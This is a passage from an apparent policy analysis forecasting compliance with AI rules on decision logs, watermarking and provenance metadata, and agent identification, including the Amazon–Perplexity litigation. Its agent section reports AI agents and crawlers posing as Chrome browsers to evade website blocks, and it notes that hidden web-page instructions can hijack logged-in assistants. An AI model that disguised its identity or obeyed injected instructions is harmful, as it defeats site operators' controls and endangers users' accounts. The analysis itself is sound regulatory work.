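Someone would have to do a count to settle the first three forecasts. The EU's public database of high-risk systems can't supply the sample, because exempt systems don't have to register. An authority could instead pick 100 employers, lenders and public bodies at random from those using such systems and ask each to reconstruct a past decision. If half could do it, the true share would probably be between 40 and 60 percent, which would rule out two thirds. A research group could ask the same questions but couldn't compel answers, so companies with good logs would be overrepresented in its results. If nobody has published a suitable count by the end of 2030, the three forecasts should lapse.

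### The change that would help most

Spot checks against records the company doesn't control would improve the outlook for compliance most. With recruitment software, for example, an auditor could collect 20 rejection emails from applicants, send the reference numbers to the company and ask for the matching log entries. If the company had failed to log 10 percent of its decisions, there would be an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of the 20 entries was missing. American trucking rules similarly require firms to keep delivery papers and expense receipts, which inspectors can compare with a driver's log.

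An authority can do more of these checks because they can be done by post. In the earlier example of the recruitment software company, an inspector visited 5 percent of providers a year and recognised a nearly useless log 10 percent of the time. If postal checks reached 30 percent of providers a year and exposed 90 percent of useless logs, and four fifths of those cases ended in a penalty, the yearly chance of a penalty from these checks alone would be about 22 percent. Adding the applicants' lawyers and employees who report their employer would raise it to about 23 percent, just above the 22.5 percent at which proper logs become the better choice for that company.

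The checks need a safeguard against a company writing the missing entries after the letter arrives. A tamper-evident log provides one.

1. Software computes a fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the entry.
2. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link.
3. Once a day, the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as the authority or a timestamping service.

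The third step lets the outsider detect when a company has altered an entry and recomputed the whole chain, because the new chain no longer matches the fingerprint that the outsider holds. The fingerprint takes up 32 bytes and contains none of the applicants' data, so the cost and the privacy risk are negligible. A comparable rule already requires US brokers to keep their electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or with a complete trail of every change.

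Tamper evidence alone would do much less. It proves that nobody has changed an entry since the company wrote it, but the entry may have been sparse or false from the start. The American device makers who helped customers falsify logs could have sealed the false logs just as easily.

Rejection emails show only the outcome, so they can't confirm the reason recorded in the log. The log might give lack of experience as the reason when the software had reacted to something else. An auditor could test the recorded reason by running the same version of the software on the logged CV, and then again with one detail changed, such as the applicant's age. This works only if the provider keeps old versions. Many AI systems also give slightly different answers to the same input, so the auditor would have to repeat each run and compare the averages.

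## Forecasting compliance with provenance marking rules

Unlike a log, which stays on a company's servers until somebody asks for it, a provenance mark has to travel with the picture or text. It helps only if software can still read it when the content reaches a viewer who has never dealt with the company. Providers mainly use three kinds of mark, which differ in where they are placed and who can read them.

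### Text watermarks

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token, then uses a random number to choose among the plausible ones. After "The soup was hot and", for example, it might choose "tasty" or "delicious". A text watermark replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few tokens. The text reads as naturally as it would have without the watermark, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the tokens match them.

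Google's version, SynthID-Text, works roughly as follows.

1. The model draws several candidates for the next token, using its normal probabilities.
2. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a hidden score.
3. The candidates go through a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins.
4. To check a finished text, a detector recomputes the hidden scores and averages them.

Suppose each token scores 0 or 1, and the average is 0.5 in ordinary text and 0.55 in watermarked text. About 95 percent of ordinary 100-token texts will average between 0.40 and 0.60, so an average of 0.55 could easily be chance. At 1,600 tokens the range narrows to between 0.475 and 0.525, and ordinary text would rarely average 0.55.

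The watermark is also weak where few next tokens are plausible. Only one token correctly completes "2 + 2 =", and much computer code is nearly as constrained.

The detector normally needs the provider's key, so the provider decides who can check a text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that some schemes have a public key that lets anyone check the mark but not forge it. SynthID-Text does not use such a scheme.

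### Image watermarks and signed metadata

An image watermark is a pattern of small pixel changes that people don't notice but a detector can find. Some programs add it to the finished picture, while others build it into the random noise from which an image model starts. Google and OpenAI both use SynthID for their images, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). Most such detectors also belong to the provider. The main exception is an open-source library whose detector anyone can run. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which make downloadable image models, have both used it.

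Signed metadata is a note attached to the file. The usual format is C2PA, written by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes the process.

1. The program that makes the file writes down statements about it, for example that an AI model generated the image.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the content, like the one in a tamper-evident log, which ties the statements to that file.
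3. It signs the result, using a certificate from an approved authority.
4. The viewer's software recomputes the fingerprint, checks the signature and looks up the authority on a trust list.

Anyone can read C2PA metadata with free software, but the metadata is separate from the picture itself, so a screenshot doesn't contain it. A valid signature on the metadata also doesn't prove that the statements in it are true. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

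A determined person can remove any of these marks.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act sets the marking duty but doesn't name a technique. It exempts systems that only help with standard editing or that don't substantially change what the user put in, as Jarovsky notes. A spelling checker, for instance, does not have to mark its corrections.

Six independent experts wrote the details into a Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they meet the law. On its page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the European Commission promises signatories that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code. The law firm Stephenson Harwood warns that companies that haven't signed may face closer scrutiny.

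Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) summarises what the Code asks of providers.

- Images, audio and video generally need at least two layers of marking. In practice these are signed metadata and a watermark.
- Free-form text needs only a watermark, because it has no file to carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no mark.
- The provider must offer a detector, in principle free of charge. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups get free access without volume limits.
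- By 2 February 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors interoperable. They can agree on a common way to query them, embed a signpost that names the right detector, or run a shared one.

Provenance marking uses two layers, metadata and a watermark, because they fail in different circumstances. If metadata survives 40 percent of uploads, a watermark survives 90 percent, and the losses are independent, at least one survives 94 percent of uploads (1 − 0.6 × 0.1). But a website can use a surviving watermark only if it can read it, and until providers' detectors work together, it has to try each one in turn.

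A common format for metadata already exists. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, says that C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's criteria. The coordination problem was choosing a format, and the industry had largely solved it before the law applied.

### China and California

China's labelling measures and a mandatory national standard took effect on 1 September 2025. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50.

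| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Images, audio, video |
| Generators covered | All providers serving the EU | Services offered to the public | Those with over a million monthly users |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required, in the metadata | Required |
| Visible label | Required for deepfakes and some published text | Required for most content that could mislead | The user must be able to add one |
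| Duty on platforms | Voluntary under the Code | Read the metadata and label the post | Read and show provenance data from 1 January 2027 |

The last row shows the most important difference. In China, a platform that finds a hidden mark has to tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the person posting says AI was involved, it labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If it has neither a mark nor a declaration but detects signs of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated. WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and Xiaohongshu introduced labelling features when the rules took effect.

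California's amendment will also forbid large platforms from knowingly removing provenance data that meets a recognised standard. The EU's Code only encourages platforms to keep the metadata on uploaded content, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out.

### Who has signed

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

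The providers include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, but not several other major companies: Midjourney, Stability AI, xAI, Adobe, Runway, ElevenLabs, Amazon, ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The number of signatories and the gaps in the list are poor guides to how much marking companies do. The number of phone companies that hold a token for signing calls is a similarly misleading guide to how many calls are signed. The provider section includes Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, which produce a tiny share of the world's synthetic images. Adobe helped to found the coalition behind C2PA and was marking its images before the law required it. A company may also stay off the list because it prefers to comply with the law in its own way.

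### What one signatory delivers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an unusually specific account of its marking. In November 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 18 models and three kinds of marking: watermarks in text from Anthropic's own services, watermarks in text sold through cloud companies, and C2PA metadata on files. Fourteen models had all three, though for some the rollout on Amazon's cloud service was not yet complete. Four older models had only one. Anthropic had until 2 December, when the grace period for older systems ended, to add the missing marking to those four or withdraw them from the EU.

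The page also lists exceptions. One older model may not reliably carry the watermark under some settings. Short passages carry too little signal, and some platforms and file types don't support every kind of mark. So a missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

A mark doesn't show that Claude wrote the text, either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says proofreading often changes too few words for the mark to register. A translation does carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word.

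Anyone can check a file with Anthropic's free tool, but the company's text detector was still in what it calls private preview. Regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups could request access, as could businesses that must check their own output. Ordinary readers could not. Anthropic considers this consistent with the Code.

There is a case for restricting the use of watermark detectors. Suppose a detector finds 59 percent of watermarked essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If a teacher checks 1,000 essays and 20 are watermarked, the detector will flag about 12 correctly and 10 wrongly. If 300 are watermarked, it will flag 177 correctly and only 7 wrongly. A flag is therefore much less reliable where cheating is rare, and United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* notes that the professor or hiring manager who acts on one won't have read the provider's help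 page.

On the scale used for the V-chip, Anthropic's text mark is "switched on" and probably "working" on long prose. Readers who have no way to see it can't "use" it.

### The dispute over text quality

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 drew complaints that watermarking makes a model's writing worse, especially its code. The business press reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions.

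The objection that watermarks make text worse is true of one family, which uses a key to raise the probability of favoured words. An earlier study found that programs with such a watermark on every token failed their tests more often. SynthID-Text can run in a mode that leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the source of randomness. Each answer is then as good on average as it would have been without the watermark, although repeated answers to one question may become more alike.

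Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no difference in users' ratings. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, one of the Code's co-chairs, told journalists that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts, which is why the Code exempts them.

Nemecek and colleagues checked the claim independently of the vendors. They ran the open version of SynthID-Text on two downloadable models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 questions, they generated one answer with the watermark and two without it, to compare the watermark's effect with ordinary variation between runs. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

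| Test | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| How often a judge preferred the watermarked prose | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Programs that worked, with the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that worked, without it | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

The watermark made no more difference to prose than running the model again. It cost Llama about three working programs in a hundred and Gemma none. (The judge was another language model, and all the prompts were in English.)

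The bottom rows matter more for compliance. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts, the detector missed about three in five watermarked passages at the length where the Code's duty begins. On code it did little better than chance. A provider's own detector may do better than the simple one in this test. Contrary to the objection that watermarks ruin code, the code is nearly unharmed, but only because it contains hardly any watermark.

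Outsiders can't run this experiment on Claude or Gemini because they can't turn the watermark off and compare. They also can't tell whether a provider omits the watermark from code altogether, or uses a separate key for each customer, which would let it trace a text to that customer. Anthropic says its watermark doesn't identify anyone, but outsiders can't test that claim.

Some of the burden of compliance therefore comes from suspicion, and it falls on honest and dishonest providers alike. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but held it back, partly because it feared that the watermark would lead to false accusations and would weigh more heavily on people who write in a second language. It has now signed the Code. For text, the mandate requires something that at least one large provider had chosen not to do.

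### What audits have found

The best baseline for images is a study that predates the marking duty. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 popular image generators, most of them from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store. They made at least two images with each, saved them as a user would, and checked them for metadata and for watermarks that public detectors could read. They also searched the providers' documentation.

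They found machine-readable marks at 19 of the 50, or 38 percent, and five of those marked only some images.

| Type of service | Marked at least some images |
|---|---|
| Uses the company's own model | 8 of 10 |
| Uses another company's model over the internet | 6 of 15 |
| Runs open models on the hosting site Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| Uses others' models under its own brand | 3 of 15 |

The eight included ChatGPT and Gemini. They also included Midjourney, Runway, xAI and Adobe's Firefly, none of which is on the Code's list today. Twelve services relied on metadata, but only five of those used signed C2PA metadata. Nine put a visible label on the picture, and five of the nine let the user remove it, sometimes for a fee.

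When a company marked content from its own AI service, content from apps that rented its model often lacked the mark, much as drones sold without Remote ID rarely had it added.

In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA metadata intact, to eight social networks. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. The same month Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that platforms had labelled about 30 percent of the 516 AI-generated posts it had made on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube.

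All these tests took place before Article 50 applied, so they measured voluntary behaviour. As of 5 December 2026, three days after the grace period ended, nobody seems to have published a test of whether generators now comply.

### Marked, preserved and displayed

Viewers see a notice only if the generator marked the content, the mark survived the upload, and the platform displayed it, so the three shares multiply, as they do for signed phone calls. All three shares in the first row below are guesses. The 70 percent gives large generators more weight because they produce more output, and the other two shares were chosen to multiply to Indicator's 30 percent.

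| Change | Marked | Preserved | Displayed | Viewers see a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 60% | 50% | 21% |
| Every generator marks everything | 100% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Platforms preserve every mark | 70% | 100% | 50% | 35% |
| Platforms preserve and display 95% | 70% | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| The same, and generators mark 90% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 81% |

Article 50(2) affects the first column. Perfect compliance by every generator would add nine percentage points, while platforms could add 42 even if no generator changed its behaviour. These figures depend on the guesses, but as long as platforms lose more marks than generators omit, platforms could add more than generators.

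Images are an easier case than text. Hardly any website checks text for watermarks, and most couldn't because access to detectors is restricted. The share of synthetic text that reaches readers with a notice based on its watermark is therefore probably close to zero.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model loses control over marking as soon as somebody downloads it. The AI Act requires whoever offers a finished system, such as an app or website, to mark its output, even if the system is free and open-source. But a developer who releases only the model has no duty under Article 50, and there is no realistic way to inspect people who run it at home.

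The first draft of the Code would have required developers who signed it to apply marking at the model level. The final version only encourages this, which Slaughter and May consider consistent with the Act's wording. In April, the human rights group WITNESS (2026), which works on video evidence, had asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models and on preserving the provenance chain.

The 2025 audit suggests what those requirements could achieve. Almost all the services that named the outside model they used relied on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both companies had supplied a watermarking library with some of their models, but the audit did not detect its mark in many of the services built on them. Developers can leave out a watermark that depends on separate code. A mark built into the model would reach every service by default, at least until somebody modified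 the model.

If the few companies that make the image models that small apps use built in provenance marks, this could improve the apps' compliance more than inspecting them one by one. It would do little to stop people who set out to make unmarked images.

### Scoring the duty

The answers to the five questions change with the type of content and with the level at which one measures.

| Question | Images, at "working" | Text, at "working" | All content, at "used" |
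|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see compliance? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Is the net cost small? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is there a checkpoint? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the signal survive without many parties? | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Can penalties reach those who must comply? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Anyone can generate a picture and look for its metadata, so images score 2 for visibility. Text scores 1 because only approved organisations can use the detectors. Cost is moderate in every column. Engineering costs a large provider little, but marks can drive away customers, and platforms risk losing engagement when they display a notice. Penalties score 1 because no authority has yet fined anyone under Article 50(2). Jarovsky notes that, for marking, the lower fine ceiling for small companies also covers "small mid-caps", the next size up.

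The right-hand column scores 3, the same as call signing and CableCARD.

### Forecasts by type of provider

These forecasts are inferences from the score, the 2025 audit and the watermark tests. The claim in each row except the last is that, on 2 December 2027, a suitable detector will find a mark in at least two thirds of the group's output when that output is taken directly from the service. Text counts only if longer than 200 tokens.

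| Group | Probability | Observation that would overturn the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Large signatories: images, audio and video | 90% | An audit finds unmarked files at two or more of them |
| Large signatories: text, including code | 35% | Providers publish detection rates above 80% at 400 tokens |
| Large generators that haven't signed: images, audio and video | 75% | One of them removes marks for paying customers and no authority objects |
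| Small apps built on other companies' models | 25% | Model suppliers start marking everything they send to apps |
| Open-weight models that people run themselves | 3% | A developer releases a popular model whose built-in mark survives modification |
| All synthetic content people meet online: at least two thirds carries a visible notice | 5% | EU law obliges large platforms to read marks and display them |

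The first and third rows are higher than a score of 6 suggests because the companies were already marking. The 2025 audit found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all marked their images before any EU rule required it, so they need to add only a second layer to comply. If compliance in these two rows is good, the mandate will be only part of the reason. The small apps are a better test of the mandate, since only 11 of the 40 services outside the top group marked anything in 2025.

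The text forecast is low because the claim depends on whether watermarks can be detected. Even if every large signatory watermarked all its text, the claim would fail if half the passages were short or contained code.

Researchers could settle the image forecasts by repeating the 2025 audit, since its tools are public. An independent researcher with access to the detectors could settle the text forecast. Any forecast still unsettled at the end of 2028 should lapse.

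### Making platforms show the marks

The most useful change would be to require large platforms to check uploads for standard marks and tell viewers what they find. The EU could borrow this rule from China or from California's amendment. Platforms already process every upload, and they would warn viewers rather than block the content.

Such a duty would be easy to verify. An auditor could open ordinary accounts, upload 100 marked images from a range of generators and count the notices. If 60 appeared, the platform's true rate would be between about 50 and 70 percent. The total in the score's right-hand column would rise from 3 to 6, because outsiders could test compliance, viewers would get a warning, and only one party besides the generator would have to act.

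The rule depends on the Code's February 2027 deadline for interoperable detectors. A platform can read C2PA metadata today, but it can't be expected to run a separate watermark detector for every provider.

Platforms could reasonably object that notices might mislabel genuine pictures. In 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" labels on camera photographs that people had lightly retouched with AI tools, and changed the wording to "AI info" after photographers complained. Young and colleagues also describe deliberate attempts to make genuine pictures look synthetic, and they advise platforms to show the public only results that validate with high confidence. A good rule would therefore require a notice for valid signed metadata and strong watermark matches, and leave doubtful cases to investigators.

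Notices might also make unlabelled pictures look more trustworthy than they are. If viewers learn that synthetic images carry a notice, they will find an unmarked fake from a home computer more believable. Platforms would have to state in the notice what they checked and avoid presenting a missing notice as a sign that a picture is real.

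## Forecasting compliance with agent identification rules

Agent identification applies to an AI's actions, such as phoning a customer or buying shoes, rather than to the things it has made, which provenance marks cover. People use "agent identification" to mean three different duties.

| Duty | Who needs the signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a person that they face an AI | The person in the conversation | A clinic's phone assistant introduces itself as an AI |
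| Telling a website that a visitor is an agent | The website's software | A shop learns that a program, not a shopper, is filling the basket |
| Tying an agent to an accountable operator | Whoever has to deal with a problem | A bank traces a disputed payment to the company that ran the agent |

An agent can meet one duty and fail the others. A chat assistant that introduces itself as an AI may not reveal which company runs it, and a shopping agent can announce itself to a website without identifying anyone who could be sued.

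### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to ensure that people are told they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when they first interact with the system. The provider may omit the notice if the AI's involvement is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Only the provider has this duty, so a business that buys a phone assistant and finds a way to switch off the notice does not breach Article 50(1), although it may breach consumer law.

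Several American states have narrower rules. Since July 2019, California has banned using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A 2025 Maine law covers chatbots used in trade that could lead a reasonable consumer to think they are human. Utah generally requires a business to disclose that it is using AI only when a customer clearly asks, though members of regulated professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk conversations.

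Neither the AI Act nor US federal law requires an agent to identify itself to a website. Any such duty comes from the website's terms of service, which are a contract.

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general register of AI agents, but some industries have rules that partly serve the same purpose. US phone rules require calls that use an artificial voice to begin by naming the business responsible, and the FCC confirmed in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Since 2018, EU trading venues have had to collect a code for the algorithm behind each automated order. They can enforce this by rejecting orders that lack the code.

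Broader schemes are still proposals. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. Anyone dealing with that instance could use it to look up information such as the system's safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctioned. They thought IDs were most justified where a system can do a lot of damage, for example by moving money or contacting people. They also expected businesses that deal with agents to create some of the pressure to adopt IDs, without any legal duty.

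### The price of admitting to be a machine

Telling customers that they are talking to an AI takes one sentence, but it can cost a company sales. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers, but disclosing the chatbot's identity before the conversation reduced purchases by almost 80 percent.

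Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 million builds its own calling agent, so it is also the provider. The agent makes 200,000 calls a year, 4 percent of them lead to a sale, and each sale earns €25, so the agent earns €200,000 a year. If disclosure cut sales by 80 percent, the company would lose €160,000 a year. The maximum fine for a company of this size is €300,000, so disclosure pays only if the yearly chance of the full fine exceeds 53 percent.

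The loss was smaller when the chatbot disclosed its identity late in the call, so a company could reduce the loss and still formally comply by delaying disclosure. The EU's rule on timing prohibits this. The loss was also smaller among customers with experience of AI, so it has probably shrunk since 2019.

Companies have much less to lose when the customer calls them, because someone who wants to change a delivery address will usually keep talking to the machine.

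### How a signed web request works

Websites have long relied on visitors to identify themselves. With each request, a browser sends a short text called a user-agent string, which might identify it as Chrome on a Mac, but anyone can change this text. A website can also check the visitor's network address, but many unrelated customers of a cloud company may share the same range of addresses.

Web Bot Auth replaces a bot's typed name with a signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the protocol. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and Major works at Google.

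1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. The agent attaches three short lines of text to each request. They contain the address of the public key, a list of what the signature covers, and the signature itself.
3. The signature covers at least the name of the website and the address of the key. It carries a time of creation and an expiry time, which should be no more than 24 hours apart.
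4. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It stores the key for later visits.
5. The website decides what to do with the agent. It can admit it, limit how many pages it loads or refuse it.

The website recognises the agent by the web address, so the operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation. No authority has to approve the operator first, whereas a phone company needs a token before it can sign calls.

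A valid signature proves that whoever controls the address signed the request. It reveals "nothing about who operates the Agent", in the words of the draft, or about whether the agent is harmless. An operator with a bad reputation can switch to a new address. Meunier and Major state that the protocol is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

Signatures can also be copied. If a signature covers only the name of the website, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it on any page of that site until it expires. According to *web-bot-auth*, a technical blog post, Cloudflare therefore recommends that signatures expire after about one minute.

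Web Bot Auth helps meet the duty to tell a website about an agent. It helps identify an accountable operator only if someone has checked which company controls the web address. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard card for describing an agent, but an operator's description of itself is not an independent check.

### Where the standard stands

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, has a working group on the subject. Meunier (2025) presented the first drafts in May 2025. According to *web-bot-auth*, the group planned to submit finished specifications for approval by 30 April 2026. The first version to carry the working group's name is dated 1 September 2026, four months after that deadline, and it is still a draft.

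*The Honor System Is Ending* (Gupta, 2026) lists Claude, ChatGPT, Perplexity and the web archive Common Crawl among the operators that already support signed requests. Amazon's cloud business sells an agent browser that can sign its requests, and an Amazon engineer co-wrote the proposal for the registry.

The coordination part of agent identification is going fairly well, as companies that want websites to recognise their agents are settling on one format. However, the standard does not require an agent to sign if its operator does not want it to.

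### What agents do without a mandate

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents using public documents and correspondence with the developers. Most had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. For seven, the developers published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a website could use to verify them. Six used browser-like names and ordinary network addresses that made their traffic look human. The index mainly covers what developers document, so some agents may disclose more than it shows.

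Website owners also have years of experience with robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages bots may load and can set rules for a bot by name. Compliance is voluntary. Digiday reported that Amazon had added six more AI-related crawlers to its file, including bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral. A bot can avoid a rule that applies only to its real name by sending a false one.

For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), researchers at Duke University changed the robots.txt file on the university's websites several times and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots complied less often with strict rules than with mild ones, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. The study did not cover bots that don't identify themselves, which may comply even less.

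TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, found that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13 percent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits when publishers worry about bots, and its customers are not a random sample of websites.

Some operators argue that robots.txt doesn't apply when a person has asked for the page. Google's user-triggered fetchers, for example, generally ignore the file, according to its documentation. This exception is reasonable when a user wants to read a single page, but nearly everything an AI agent does starts with a user's request, so it could cover most agents.

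In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its web crawler. Cloudflare had set up new websites that banned all bots, then asked Perplexity's search engine about them and received detailed answers. It also reported that when websites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, they received requests from another crawler that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. Perplexity denied the accusation and said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

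### Amazon and Perplexity

The same question reached the courts through Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose built-in assistant can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use Amazon's shop. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

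Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself and that Amazon could not tell the assistant from a human.

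Amazon also argued that instructions hidden in a web page can hijack an AI assistant, which could then do real harm if it is logged in to a customer's account. Educated Guesswork points out that this is a separate issue from whether Comet presents itself as Chrome. A signed agent is just as easy to hijack as an unsigned one, though a shop could react faster if it knew which visitors were agents.

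Perplexity argued that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of the law (Bloomberg Law, *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case*, 2026). It also accused Amazon of worrying more about lost advertising than about security. Amazon disputed this and said it feared a "degraded shopping experience" (FindLaw). Amazon's advertising business, which depends on people looking at its pages, brings in roughly $56 billion a year (Modern Retail, 2025).

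The trial court granted Amazon an injunction on 9 March 2026. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused it eight days later and set it aside on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning.

1. The anti-hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without permission.
2. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions.
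3. The user's computer, not Perplexity's, then communicates with Amazon.
4. The person who accesses Amazon is therefore the user, and the assistant is a tool.

The judges limited the ruling to the anti-hacking laws and to these facts. A court might rule differently on an agent that ran on its maker's servers and contacted Amazon from there.

*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on 10 September. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with claims that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The appeals court based its reasoning on how Comet's traffic flows, so a dispute over the facts could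 matter a good deal.

For now, the ruling lowers the chance of a penalty for an agent that hides its identity. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users (quoted by the law professor Eric Goldman in comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). But those users are Amazon's customers, and a shop has little wish to sue its customers.

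### When the checkpoint refuses the honest

Amazon was able to block Muse, an AI assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, without going to court. Constantin reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse and began blocking the assistant on 20 September after Meta declined. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse couldn't see passwords.

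Amazon recognised Muse even though, according to Amazon, the agent did not identify itself. A well-known agent can't count on going unrecognised for long. But Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse altogether, so Muse probably would not have gained access just by identifying itself.

An online shop may turn away an agent because it identifies itself, whereas air traffic controllers can turn away a plane for not broadcasting its position. Suppose 30 of every 100 shops refuse an agent that identifies itself, and 5 detect and refuse one that hides. An agent that identifies itself can then use 25 fewer shops. Identification increases an agent's access only when shops refuse hidden agents more often than identified ones.

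Amazon has also been on the other side of this argument. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes an Amazon tool that copied a stationery seller's listings and bought from the seller's own website on behalf of Amazon customers. The seller, who didn't use Amazon, first noticed a run of orders from gibberish email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon".

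### Ships that stop broadcasting

Shipping shows what can happen to an identification rule when some of those it covers want to hide. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity, position and course by radio, mainly to prevent collisions. International rules have required it since the end of 2004 on ships of 300 gross tons or more on international voyages and on passenger ships of any size. Countries set many of their own rules for fishing boats, and the EU requires AIS on those longer than 15 metres.

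In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Fernando Paolo and colleagues used machine learning to find ships in satellite images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021, then checked them against the positions ships broadcast over AIS. Between 72 and 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21 to 30 percent of transport and energy vessels.

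Some of the missing vessels were not breaking a rule, since many fishing boats have no duty to broadcast. The gap between cargo ships and fishing boats has at least two causes. The law covers a larger share of cargo ships, which also have to call at ports where officials can inspect their equipment. Fishing captains also have a commercial reason for secrecy, because broadcasting their position shows rivals where the fish are.

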